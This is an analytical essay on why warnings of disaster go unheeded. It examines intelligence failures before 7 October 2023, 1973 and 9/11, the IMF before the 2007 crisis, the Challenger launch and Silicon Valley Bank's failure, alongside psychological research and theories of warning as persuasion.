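Fifty years and a day after that war began, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel. It killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. In February 2025, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published inquiries into its own conduct, and reviews of those inquiries followed.

Israeli intelligence had held Hamas's invasion plan, which it called Jericho Wall, for more than a year. The table draws mainly on two Ynetnews articles, *'Jericho Wall'* and *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, and on The Jerusalem Post's account of the intelligence inquiry.

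| When | What Israel had | What officers made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | An early outline of the plan | Some senior officers who reviewed the later version never learned of this one |
| Spring 2022 | A detailed, operational version | A framework for building up forces |
| April 2023 | Signs that led intelligence to warn of danger | A false alarm and a waste of resources |
| September 2023 | A further warning from "V.", a non-commissioned officer | A fantasy scenario |
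| Night of 6–7 October 2023 | Five signs, including newly activated SIM cards and movements in Hamas's rocket deployment | Similar to earlier events that had come to nothing |

V. worked in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. The unit had watched Hamas train for the attack and, according to Lawfare, reported on drills in which fighters took over a mock Israeli outpost. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email that V. sent to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others shortly before the attack: "It is no longer a plan only on paper". The Jerusalem Post reports that this officer had long insisted a major invasion was fantasy. He either did not pass the warnings up or passed them on vaguely around 3 October.

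One lieutenant-colonel does not bear all the blame, because most of the senior officers who discussed the plan also doubted that Hamas would carry it out. Southern Command's worst-case scenario had six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers. The real figures were 114 breaches and some 5,500 attackers, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, learned of the plan only after the war had begun. People still dispute what the politicians knew. After Prime Minister Netanyahu published his 55-page account, Bergman and Robovitz (2026) replied in a Hebrew-language investigation for ynet that the plan had reached him.

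The shared assumption was that Hamas did not want a large war. According to the IDF summary quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), officers thought the group cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting. The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* lists two further beliefs, that the border fence would stop an attack and that intelligence would give early warning of one. The Israeli army had also relied on early warning in 1973.

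On the night itself, officers explained away each sign separately. Suppose they began the evening thinking that an attack had a 1 per cent chance, and that each of the five signs was only twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One such sign raises the chance to about 2 per cent, and an officer could reasonably dismiss it. If the signs are independent, all five together multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to about 24 per cent. An officer who dismissed each sign before considering the next would still put the chance at 1 per cent after all five.

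The real figure would have been lower, because the signs were not independent and the inquiry also lists reassuring ones, such as an unusually quiet border. But even 5 per cent would have justified a step as small as recalling the battalion commanders from leave. The IDF did not issue even its lowest level of intelligence alert. Its investigators wrote that "there was no negligence that night, but there was a rigid mindset", and thought the IDF would probably have issued an alert if one authority had seen the whole picture.

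The agents' response to the SIM cards shows how reasonable the mistake could feel. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, also investigated itself and found that agents dismissed the activation of 45 cards because a similar number had been activated in the same period a year earlier, when nothing happened (Michigan Public, 2025). During the war, however, IDF intelligence learned that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. If the earlier SIM cards were part of the October 2022 near-attack, the agents were reassured by a comparison that should have alarmed them. Similarly, the people who gave the April 2023 warning had been nearly right, but their colleagues counted it against them.

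Israel National News reports that a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the quality of the IDF's inquiries, concluded in November 2025 that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. The outlet's *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, another retired general, examined how the military handled the Hamas plan and blamed the military's reliance on technology. Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026) finds groupthink and contempt for the enemy in both wars.

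All of them knew the outcome, so they may overrate how clear the signs were. V. never came close to giving a date, and by September 2023 she had been warning for more than a year. Her reports were good grounds for stationing more troops along the border that summer, but much weaker grounds for expecting an attack on one particular Saturday.

### Misjudging growth

In the Israeli cases, officials underestimated the chance of an attack. When a harm grows over time, people can also accept that the danger is real and still wait, because they expect it to be only a little greater next week.

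In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the beginning of a series that grew exponentially and asked them to continue it by intuition. One series was an index of pollution that ran 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index reaches roughly 22,000 after five more years. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Participants who received an explanation of exponential growth did no better, and neither did people with daily experience of growing processes.

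Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies with American participants in late March 2020, while COVID-19 was spreading quickly, published as *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In the first, participants thought cases were growing in more of a straight line than they were, and conservatives made this error more than liberals. In the other two, the researchers told some participants about the error and instructed them to avoid it. These participants gave higher estimates of the growth and supported social distancing more than the others.

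The two papers seem to disagree about whether instruction works. One possible reason is that Wagenaar and Sagaria asked whether people came close to the right answer, whereas Lammers and his colleagues asked mainly whether they moved towards it. People can raise their estimates a good deal and still guess far too low. Greater support in a survey also does not show that a minister would order a lockdown sooner.

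The effect on a decision can still be large. In the earlier example, acting costs 1 million and the harm would grow from 2.5 to 12.5 million during a week's wait for certain news, so acting at once is better above a probability of about 9 per cent. Suppose an official knows that the harm has just doubled in three days, from 1.25 to 2.5 million, and assumes it will keep growing by the same amount each day. The official then expects it to grow by only about 2.9 million in the week, which raises the cut-off to about 26 per cent. Given a 15 per cent warning, the official will wait, based on a calculation that looks sensible.

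### Preferring harm by inaction

In *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but might itself kill some children. They then asked how large a risk from the vaccine people would accept. Anyone who wanted only the fewest deaths would accept any risk below 10 in 10,000, but many participants would accept only a much smaller one. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm that comes from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm that comes from acting.

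In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that the questionnaires in the earlier vaccination studies were flawed, and they found little sign of the bias when they used revised ones. Baron and Ritov responded with new experiments in which the bias appeared again.

A related result has held up better. In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron had people judge a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. In one version he recommends a dish that will make the opponent sick, and in another he keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. People tended to judge the recommendation as worse. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the study in 2020 and found the same pattern. People seem to blame action more than inaction, but it is less certain how much this affects their choices when lives are at stake.

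Even the vaccine result is too small to explain most ignored warnings. A participant who would accept at most 5 deaths from the vaccine to prevent 10 from the disease is treating one death caused by acting as equal to two caused by not acting. An official who doubled the cost of acting in the same way would raise the probability needed for action from 2 per cent to 4 per cent, and would still act on a 20 per cent forecast. To ignore that forecast, the official would have to treat the cost of acting as more than ten times its actual size. Fear for their career might lead an official to do that, as The Cipher Brief's essay suggests, but then the cause is what the organization punishes.

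### The same people and other warnings

If these habits of thought are universal, officials who responded well had them too. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* describes how Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines on 5 October 1973, although Zeira thought war extremely unlikely. The next morning Meir approved full mobilization, and the Agranat Commission praised her for deciding quickly despite weighty political considerations. That morning she and Dayan also refused Elazar's request for a pre-emptive air strike because they feared the diplomatic risk.

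Over those two days the leaders accepted the less burdensome measure first and the more burdensome one once war seemed certain, and they refused the one with the greatest diplomatic risk. This looks more like weighing each measure's burdens and risks than a general blindness to warnings. They misjudged how likely war was and how long the regular army could hold alone.

The explanation is stronger when it names the belief that a warning contradicts. Before October 2023 the IDF saw rockets as the main threat from Gaza, and Ynetnews reports that it gave that threat most of its intelligence resources. It thought a large ground attack unrealistic and discussed Jericho Wall twice in its Operations Directorate in 2022. Warnings about rockets fitted what officers expected and got staff and money, whereas accepting a warning about an invasion would have meant reconsidering the assumption behind the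 troop numbers, the fence and years of policy. On this account, warnings should fail most often when they contradict an assumption on which existing plans depend, which people can check in advance. But most such assumptions are true, and nobody can reconsider them all.

### What dissent roles and structured analysis have achieved

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli Military Intelligence set up a department to argue against the prevailing estimate. The Jerusalem Post describes it as small and almost powerless before 2023, and it did not prevent the surprise Hamas attack in October of that year. In the weeks before the attack, the military also set up "red teams" to question the belief that Hamas was deterred. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed with that belief. A further report was due in November.

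Experiments suggest that such roles help somewhat. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled earlier studies and found that groups decided better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. But Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that people who heard a sincere dissenter had more original thoughts than people who heard someone playing devil's advocate. Zeira's branch already had several sincere dissenters, one of whom was reprimanded.

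Structured methods have a weaker record than their popularity suggests. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists every explanation and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. In theory, this stops people from explaining signs away one at a time. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared two groups of working analysts from the same cohort. One group was trained in the method and used it, and the other used no set method. The group that used the method was slightly less accurate.

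The researchers then made each analyst's probabilities consistent with one another and averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. The method doesn't require anyone to become more open-minded, and it gives some weight to the few who disagree. It could have used the estimates of Zeira's dissenting officers in 1973, but in 2023 V.'s estimate would first have had to reach whoever did the averaging.

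## The view that organizations filter warnings out

V.'s warnings about Hamas went to a divisional intelligence officer who thought a major invasion was fantasy, and the chief of staff learned of the invasion plan only after the war had begun. Some researchers think warnings that have to pass through several people usually fail this way. In their view, someone in the organization nearly always sees the danger, but its layers, departments and career incentives keep the news from anyone who can act. This can happen even when everyone involved is intelligent and well informed.

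Suppose a warning has to pass through five managers, and each passes on four out of five warnings. Only about a third of the warnings (0.8⁵) reach the top. This can happen even if every manager has a fair reason for each warning they stop.

The director at the top also learns less from silence than she might think. Suppose she considers a danger 20 per cent likely and knows that someone on the ground would certainly spot and report it. If every report reached her, silence would mean there was no danger. With five managers in between, silence should lower her estimate only to about 14 per cent.

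### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when it has nothing to do with them. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect in 1970, short for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the two designed their experiment to rule out other motives, such as an expected reward or punishment. Participants took a telephone message asking a stranger to call home about good or bad news. They were more willing to tell the stranger what kind of news it was when the news was good.

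*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, a 1979 field experiment, found something similar among people who could expect neither thanks nor blame. The researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Except in Madrid, finders returned more cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important, which is when an organization most needs to receive it.

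Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's mark in an exam the friend needed to pass to graduate on time. Among the 309 students in the main analysis, reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did.

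A messenger in a boardroom may have much more to lose than someone in an imagined talk between friends. But if the result carries over, a rule against punishing messengers would remove only part of their reluctance.

### Organizational silence

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can spread through a whole organization as employees come to share a belief that speaking up is unwise. People who have never tried it pick up the belief from their colleagues. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken write that employees expect trouble if they speak up and doubt that it would change anything. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

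They also report that 85 per cent of their interviewees had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, they interviewed 40 full-time employees, so 85 per cent is 34 people. Someone could also say yes because of a single awkward meeting. The interviews are good evidence that silence is common, but they do not show how often it keeps a serious warning from a leader who would have acted on it.

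### The International Monetary Fund, 2004 to 2007

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of risks. Its Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF gave few clear warnings in the years before the global financial crisis, which began in mid-2007, and that its main message was continued optimism.

The IMF publishes two flagship reports, the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Between 2004 and 2007 the stability report mentioned many of the risks that later caused the crisis, but only in general terms and without estimating their scale. The *Outlook* was more optimistic, and its view dominated the IMF's public statements. In April 2004 it called the world's prospects "among the rosiest" in a decade, and as late as August 2007 the IMF's management described them as "very favorable". In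 April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, both reports discussed the growing share of unconventional mortgages but concluded that a slower housing market would probably have little effect on the financial sector.

The clearest warning came from the IMF's own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, at a Federal Reserve conference in August 2005. He said that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and lead to a liquidity crisis, in which even sound borrowers struggle to raise cash. He advised preparing for a "low probability but highly costly downturn", which is the reasoning behind the cost-loss rule. The IMF posted the speech on its website but, according to its Independent Evaluation Office, then changed neither its work programme nor its flagship reports. The evaluators most often heard that colleagues had thought Rajan's scenario improbable. Some people said that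 others at the IMF objected to him taking the lead on financial matters. The evaluators concluded that nobody was clearly responsible for following up.

The IMF's departments also worked separately. In a survey, almost half of respondents in the departments that cover individual countries said they seldom or never used the stability report. Other departments usually commented on a draft after its writers had made up their minds.

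Several senior staff told the evaluators that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and staff saw that nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that turned out wrong. The cost-loss rule applies to people who give warnings as well as those who receive them. Suppose an economist would gain a little credit from a correct warning about a powerful member country, would lose four times as much from a false one, and loses nothing by staying silent, whether or not the crisis comes. She should speak only if she thinks the crisis is more than 80 per cent likely. The organization may need to hear about the danger at 10 or 15 per cent, but its incentives keep her quiet at that level.

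Staff who worked on the United States reported no open pressure to change their message, but staff who worked on some other large economies did. Many held back without anyone asking them to, and one explained that "you're owned by these governments".

The IMF's treatment of Ireland and Britain is the best evidence that a member's power mattered. Both countries had property booms, and the same unit of the IMF's European department covered them. The unit pointed out that Ireland's financial system was exposed to an overheated property market. In Britain it concentrated on how falling house prices would affect consumer spending, and paid little attention to the banks. Both are advanced economies, so a general belief that advanced economies were safe cannot explain the difference. But respect for Britain's large and expert central bank might explain it as well as fear does, and the evaluators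 thought staff were sometimes in awe of the authorities in the leading economies. The contrast was also a matter of degree, since in mid-2006 the IMF still called the outlook for Ireland's financial system positive.

In 2001 the IMF began the Vulnerability Exercise, a procedure for spotting countries at risk, and applied it only to emerging economies. Run on data from September 2007, the exercise rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as medium or high risk. Some senior staff and directors had suggested in 2003 and 2004 that it should cover advanced economies too. The reasons for leaving them out are not entirely clear, but some senior staff said it would have been an uncomfortable subject to raise with those governments. In 2009, IMF staff ran a new version on data from 2006, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk. They had designed the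 new version after the crisis, so these ratings are weaker evidence than they appear to be that the exercise could have detected the risks in advance.

### What the IMF's staff replied

Some of the evaluation's findings do not support the view that the organization filtered the warnings out. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that analytical weaknesses were central to some of the most obvious failures. Most staff believed that markets would largely regulate themselves and that advanced economies were unlikely to have crises. The evaluators called this groupthink, in which a close-knit group stops questioning its basic assumptions. They also found that what staff told the board in confidential sessions largely matched what the IMF said in public. If many people had seen the crisis coming and kept quiet in public, they would probably have expressed more alarm in those sessions, although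 staff who feared for their careers might have been careful there too.

In a January 2011 reply, IMF staff accepted that the IMF had failed to call attention to the growing risks and agreed with the thrust of the recommendations. But they thought groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They said staff had arguably considered the contrary views, weighed them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence, and judged wrongly. They also pointed out that the vast majority of financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had failed to see the crisis coming. Most of those experts did not depend on the IMF for promotion, so the IMF's incentives can hardly explain why they missed it.

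The evaluators and the staff also disagreed about data. The evaluators said that staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had, including figures on credit growth and debt, and that in April 2008 the IMF estimated losses of up to 1 trillion dollars without access to any more data. The staff replied that they had lacked information on individual banks, which could have shown whether new financial products were spreading risk or concentrating it. Better data would have helped, but the existing data were worrying enough to justify asking for more.

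The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of emphasizing risks. The staff's most important objection was that this would encourage officials to list every risk as a matter of form, which would produce more false alarms and make members less likely to listen. The stability report already had some of this problem before the crisis, since it listed many risks without clearly explaining how they were connected.

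### When deviations come to seem normal

A warning can also lose its force without anyone suppressing it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

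Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They studied it, concluded that the joint still had enough margin, and approved further flights. When they found more damage after later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and it seemed less serious. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that the managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision looked reasonable given the previous one.

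On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching with the boosters' O-ring seals colder than 12°C, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Managers at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute.

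The commission also showed how the engineers and managers could have told a normal deviation from a dangerous one. They had compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that the O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 17°C or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 19°C or warmer.

### Silicon Valley Bank

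Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and the funds that invest in them, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover, and it put much of the money into long-term securities. The securities lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, and clients began to withdraw their money. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a large loss on a sale of securities. The next day clients took out more than 40 billion dollars, and on 10 March the bank failed.

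The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised the bank, reviewed the failure in under seven weeks. The reviewers were its own staff but had not directly supervised the bank, and they acknowledged that they wrote with the benefit of hindsight. They found that the bank had broken limits on interest-rate risk and on liquidity, its ability to pay out cash on demand.

The bank measured interest-rate risk in two ways. The short-term measure estimated how a change in rates would affect income over about a year. The long-term measure, the economic value of equity, was the present value of what the bank owned minus the present value of what it owed. According to the Federal Reserve review, the bank breached its limits on the long-term measure on and off from 2017. The board's formal statement of how much risk it would accept included only the short-term measure. Managers reported the breaches to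 the board's risk committee, but the reviewers found no evidence that they had told the full board.

In April 2022 the managers responded to a breach by changing the model to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. A simplified bank with invented figures shows why this reduces the modelled loss. The bank has 100 million dollars in securities, 90 million in deposits and 10 million in equity. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the securities lose 5 per cent of their value, or 5 million. The bank gains on its deposits, because it can keep using money on which it pays little interest for as long as the deposits stay. If the model assumes three years, the gain is 2.7 million and the net loss is 2.3 million, or 23 per cent of equity. If it assumes five years, the gain is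 4.5 million and the net loss is 0.5 million, or 5 per cent of equity. The bank would then be well within a 15 per cent limit, although its securities and deposits have not changed.

The reviewers considered the assumption unsupported, because many of the deposits were new and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner. The bank later went over its limit again. Between March and July 2022, it had also removed all the hedges that protected its income against rising rates.

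From mid-2022 the bank ran a new stress test, which estimated whether it could meet heavy withdrawals for 30 and 90 days. At the end of August the 30-day test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion. Managers and supervisors both called this an "operational" shortfall, because the bank lacked arrangements for turning its assets into cash quickly. The reviewers thought the shortfall breached a federal regulation. In October the managers changed two assumptions in the test, which reduced the cash it required by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to look at them in a 2023 review.

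The supervisors were slow to escalate their concerns, as the Federal Reserve's record of their work shows.

| When | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | The bank was breaching its long-term interest-rate limit | Gave advice at most, and issued no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in its plans for heavy withdrawals | Issued six findings and put off a downgrade |
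| May 2022 | Ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Issued three findings that required immediate attention |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses, and shortfalls in the stress test | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Income was falling when the bank's model had predicted a rise | Issued one finding and planned a further downgrade |
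| February 2023 | The bank had large unrealized losses | Briefed the Federal Reserve's governors, for information |

Supervisors took more than seven months to develop the enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In 2022, they had also discussed an examination devoted to interest-rate risk, but put it off until the third quarter of 2023.

According to the Federal Reserve review, the new supervisory team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient in late 2021. The team and senior colleagues delayed because they decided they lacked the necessary support, as an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. Staff also repeatedly told the reviewers that the culture had changed after 2018. They felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing one, although no written policy required this. In 2021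 they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped it because they felt that policymakers would not pursue it. This is close to what Morrison and Milliken describe, since the staff gave up before anyone refused.

A rival reading is that the supervisors spoke up often but about the wrong things. *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), evidence to a committee of the House of Representatives, argues that they concentrated on compliance and immaterial risks. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. On the Federal Reserve's list, 13 of them, including the earliest, concern computer systems, data or cybersecurity, six concern liquidity, and one concerns interest-rate risk.

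The warning did reach the top of the Federal Reserve. On 1 December 2022 the supervisory team sent senior officials a memo reporting that Silicon Valley Bank's clients had withdrawn a net 49 billion dollars that year. On 14 February 2023, according to the Federal Reserve review, staff briefed the governors on banks with large unrealized losses and used Silicon Valley Bank as an example. They did not present the bank as an urgent danger, and it failed 24 days later. Filtering can explain why the bank's full board did not hear about the breaches and why the downgrade took so long, but not why nobody acted urgently on the memo. American law requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital had not fallen that far.

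### What leaders gain from prevention

Leaders may also have little reason to want the warning. At Silicon Valley Bank, executives' bonuses depended on return on equity and shareholder return. The board committee that set their pay knew that risk management was weak but decided not to cut the bonuses for fear that executives would leave. The bank paid some bonuses for 2022 on the day it failed.

Elected leaders can also have little incentive to prepare for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. A president who wanted only votes would therefore neglect preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented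 about 15 dollars in future damage.

These estimates come from past votes, and places that receive disaster money differ in other ways from places that do not. Voters can also behave this way without being foolish, because they can see a relief payment but can't easily see the damage a raised levee prevented.

### The same faults in organizations that acted

The IMF's departments had long worked separately before the crisis. The evaluators noted that earlier reviews had reported many of the same faults for over a decade. Despite these faults, the IMF repeatedly warned some smaller advanced economies and emerging markets during those years, and its staff were more willing to raise financial concerns with Switzerland, whose authorities appreciated it. The faults seem to have mattered most when a warning would have offended a powerful member or contradicted what most staff believed.

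Inquiries look for faults where something has gone wrong, but a fault that is common everywhere explains little. Suppose thorough investigators would find silence and poor cooperation in 90 per cent of organizations that suffered a disaster and in 80 per cent of those that did not. If 1 per cent of organizations suffer a disaster, one in which investigators find these faults has about a 1.1 per cent chance of being among them. If investigators would find the faults in only 20 per cent of organizations without a disaster, the chance rises to about 4.3 per cent. The 80 per cent figure seems more realistic, since 85 per cent of Morrison and Milliken's interviewees had kept quiet about something.

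The Silicon Valley Bank review makes one useful comparison, between the bank's number of open findings and the number at similar banks. But it does not show how often those banks breached their own limits or adjusted their models afterwards, so we can't tell whether Silicon Valley Bank's breaches were a rare danger sign or a common lapse that rarely causes a bank to fail.

Warnings are hard to judge before the outcome is known. For example, in November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, and Reuters reported that the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is too early to say whether regulators and lenders will act on the warning, or whether they should.

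## The view that warners fail to persuade

A warning can reach the right person in time and still fail, because that person doubts it or thinks other things matter more. Some researchers put much of the responsibility on the warner. In their view, a warning is an attempt to persuade, and many fail because the recipient does not trust the warner or cannot tell from the wording what to do.

### The theory of Meyer, De Franco and Otto

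The most developed version of this view is in *Warning about War* (2019) by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who also re-examined the supposed warnings of the Rwandan genocide. The book compares Rwanda with Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and covers warnings to the American, British and German governments and to three international organizations.

In the chapter *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, Meyer and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of claim that a warning can contain. "Fighting will probably break out in the north by June" is a knowledge claim. "Refugees will then cross your border" is a relevance claim, because it gives the recipient a reason to care. "Send observers by April" is an action claim. Many warnings contain only a knowledge claim. Meyer and his co-authors also treat success as a matter of degree, since a warning may win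 a minister's attention or change her mind without leading to preventive action.

In the concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, they name six factors that matter most:

- how hard the danger was to diagnose;
- how much the recipient's government had at stake politically in the country concerned;
- the ability and credibility of warners inside the government, such as diplomats and intelligence analysts;
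- how far a small group of able and credible outsiders, such as journalists and aid workers, took up the cause;
- how many other issues were competing for attention;
- the policy preferences that recipients already had.

Only two of these factors, the insiders' credibility and the outsiders' engagement, describe the warners. A gifted diplomat will probably fail if she warns her government during another crisis about a country where it has little at stake.

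The theory responds to the claim that leaders knew enough but lacked the political will to act. That claim assumes the leaders received a clear warning and believed it. But Meyer and his co-authors found that most of the reports people now cite were not presented as warnings, or contained warnings that were heavily hedged or buried in routine reporting. A general lack of will also cannot explain why the same governments accept some warnings and reject others. Will could vary from case to case, but that variation would then need explaining.

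Leaders also have some reason to be suspicious. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, points out that experts rarely encounter warnings in their own work, whereas officials hear them constantly, usually along with a request for money. Officials therefore learn to look for what the person giving the warning might gain.

According to Meyer, the most effective warners already have the decision-maker's personal trust and a good record. They know what the decision-maker cares about, share the same broad political outlook, and accept some risk to their own careers. Mukesh Kapila, a UN official, took such a risk when he warned about Darfur on BBC radio in 2004. One of the most successful warnings the researchers found described the human suffering and also mentioned that the conflict would trouble evangelical Christians at home and could lead to lost votes.

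If leaders listen mainly to people who share their outlook, the person who knows most may be the wrong one to deliver a warning. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers were right about Crimea, but their colleagues attributed their warnings to hostility to Russia. Meyer suggests that a warner in this position should look for someone the leader trusts to deliver the message, such as a scientist on an official committee, or join others in an open letter.

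### Dahl's argument for specific warnings

Erik Dahl, a former intelligence officer, puts more weight on what the message contains. Most studies of surprise attack look only at failures, but his *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* also examines attacks that American intelligence anticipated.

Dahl's main pair of cases is Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway, six months later. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he found that in both cases intelligence officers had the information, analysed it and presented it. Commanders were not receptive to warnings of a carrier attack on Pearl Harbor, but Admiral Nimitz and others were receptive before Midway. For terrorist attacks, Dahl gave roughly equal weight to receptivity and to the lack of specific intelligence that anyone could act on. According to START, a terrorism research consortium, he concluded that success depends on precise,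 tactical intelligence and decision-makers who are willing to listen, not primarily on more imagination or better analysis.

Strategic warning is notice that an enemy intends to attack, and tactical warning is notice of roughly where, when or how. Suppose officials receive a report of a 60 per cent chance that one of a hundred embassies will be attacked next month. Closing an embassy costs 1 million and an attack would cost 50 million, so closing one is worthwhile only if its chance of being attacked is above 2 per cent. Each embassy's chance is only 0.6 per cent, so officials should close none of them even if they fully believe the report. If the report narrowed the list to ten embassies, each would have a 6 per cent chance, and officials should close all ten.

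A more eloquent report about a hundred embassies would not change this. It could still justify cheap precautions at all of them.

Dahl's comparison is better evidence than a study of failures alone, but Midway was an easier test. By June 1942 the United States was at war with Japan and its commanders had already been surprised once, so they needed less persuading. Meyer gives a similar example from 2001, when fresh memories of the war in Kosovo helped preventive action in Macedonia.

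### The warnings before 11 September 2001

Strategic warnings in the summer of 2001 did not prevent the 9/11 attacks. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its report, the President's Daily Brief contained more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September. On 28 June Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, wrote that a major attack or series of attacks was likely in July. One senior CIA official told the commission that he and a colleague had considered resigning so they could go public.

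The government did respond to the warnings, but almost entirely abroad. The military raised the protection of its troops in six countries to the highest level, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. About 20 countries took part in operations against cells linked to al-Qaeda.

At home, the Federal Aviation Administration issued a few security directives that summer, none of which tightened checkpoints or security on board aircraft. On 5 July the CIA briefed several domestic agencies, whose representatives understood that they could not send advisories to their field staff. The commission attributed the contrast partly to the reports, whose few specific details concerned targets overseas. It also found that domestic agencies, unlike those working abroad, had no "playbook" for such threats.

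President Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on 6 August with an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", the 36th item that year about bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first about a possible attack inside the country. Two of the analysts who prepared it saw it as a chance to tell the President that the danger was current and serious.

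The President told the commission that he had read the article as historical. Most of its evidence did date from 1997 to 1999, including television interviews with bin Laden, a report of a cell in New York and a failed plot against Los Angeles airport. The newer material came at the end. The FBI had noticed suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, and a caller to an American embassy had said in May that bin Laden's supporters were in the United States planning an attack with explosives. The article added that the FBI was conducting about 70 related investigations, which Bush remembered finding heartening. A reader could infer from the figure that the FBI was already responding to the threat.

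The article gave no probability or date and proposed no action. In the terms of Meyer and his co-authors, it made a strong knowledge claim but no action claim. The commission found no sign that the President and his advisers discussed the threat of an attack in the United States again before 11 September.

Specific intelligence did turn up later that month. On 21 August an FBI analyst working at the CIA found a cable reporting that Nawaf al-Hazmi, an al-Qaeda operative, had flown to Los Angeles in January 2000. The next day she and a colleague learned that his associate Khalid al-Mihdhar had entered the country on 4 July. The colleague told the FBI's New York office that she wanted it to start looking as soon as possible, but she labelled the formal request she sent on 28 August "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. Two weeks later both men helped hijack the aircraft that hit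 the Pentagon.

These details support Dahl on the value of specific intelligence and Meyer on the importance of form, but they leave room for other explanations. The 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, whereas Dahl doubts that more imagination is the answer. The commission could not be certain that the summer's alarming reports were connected to the attacks of 11 September. If the reports concerned another plot, a more persuasive version might have prompted even more precautions overseas.

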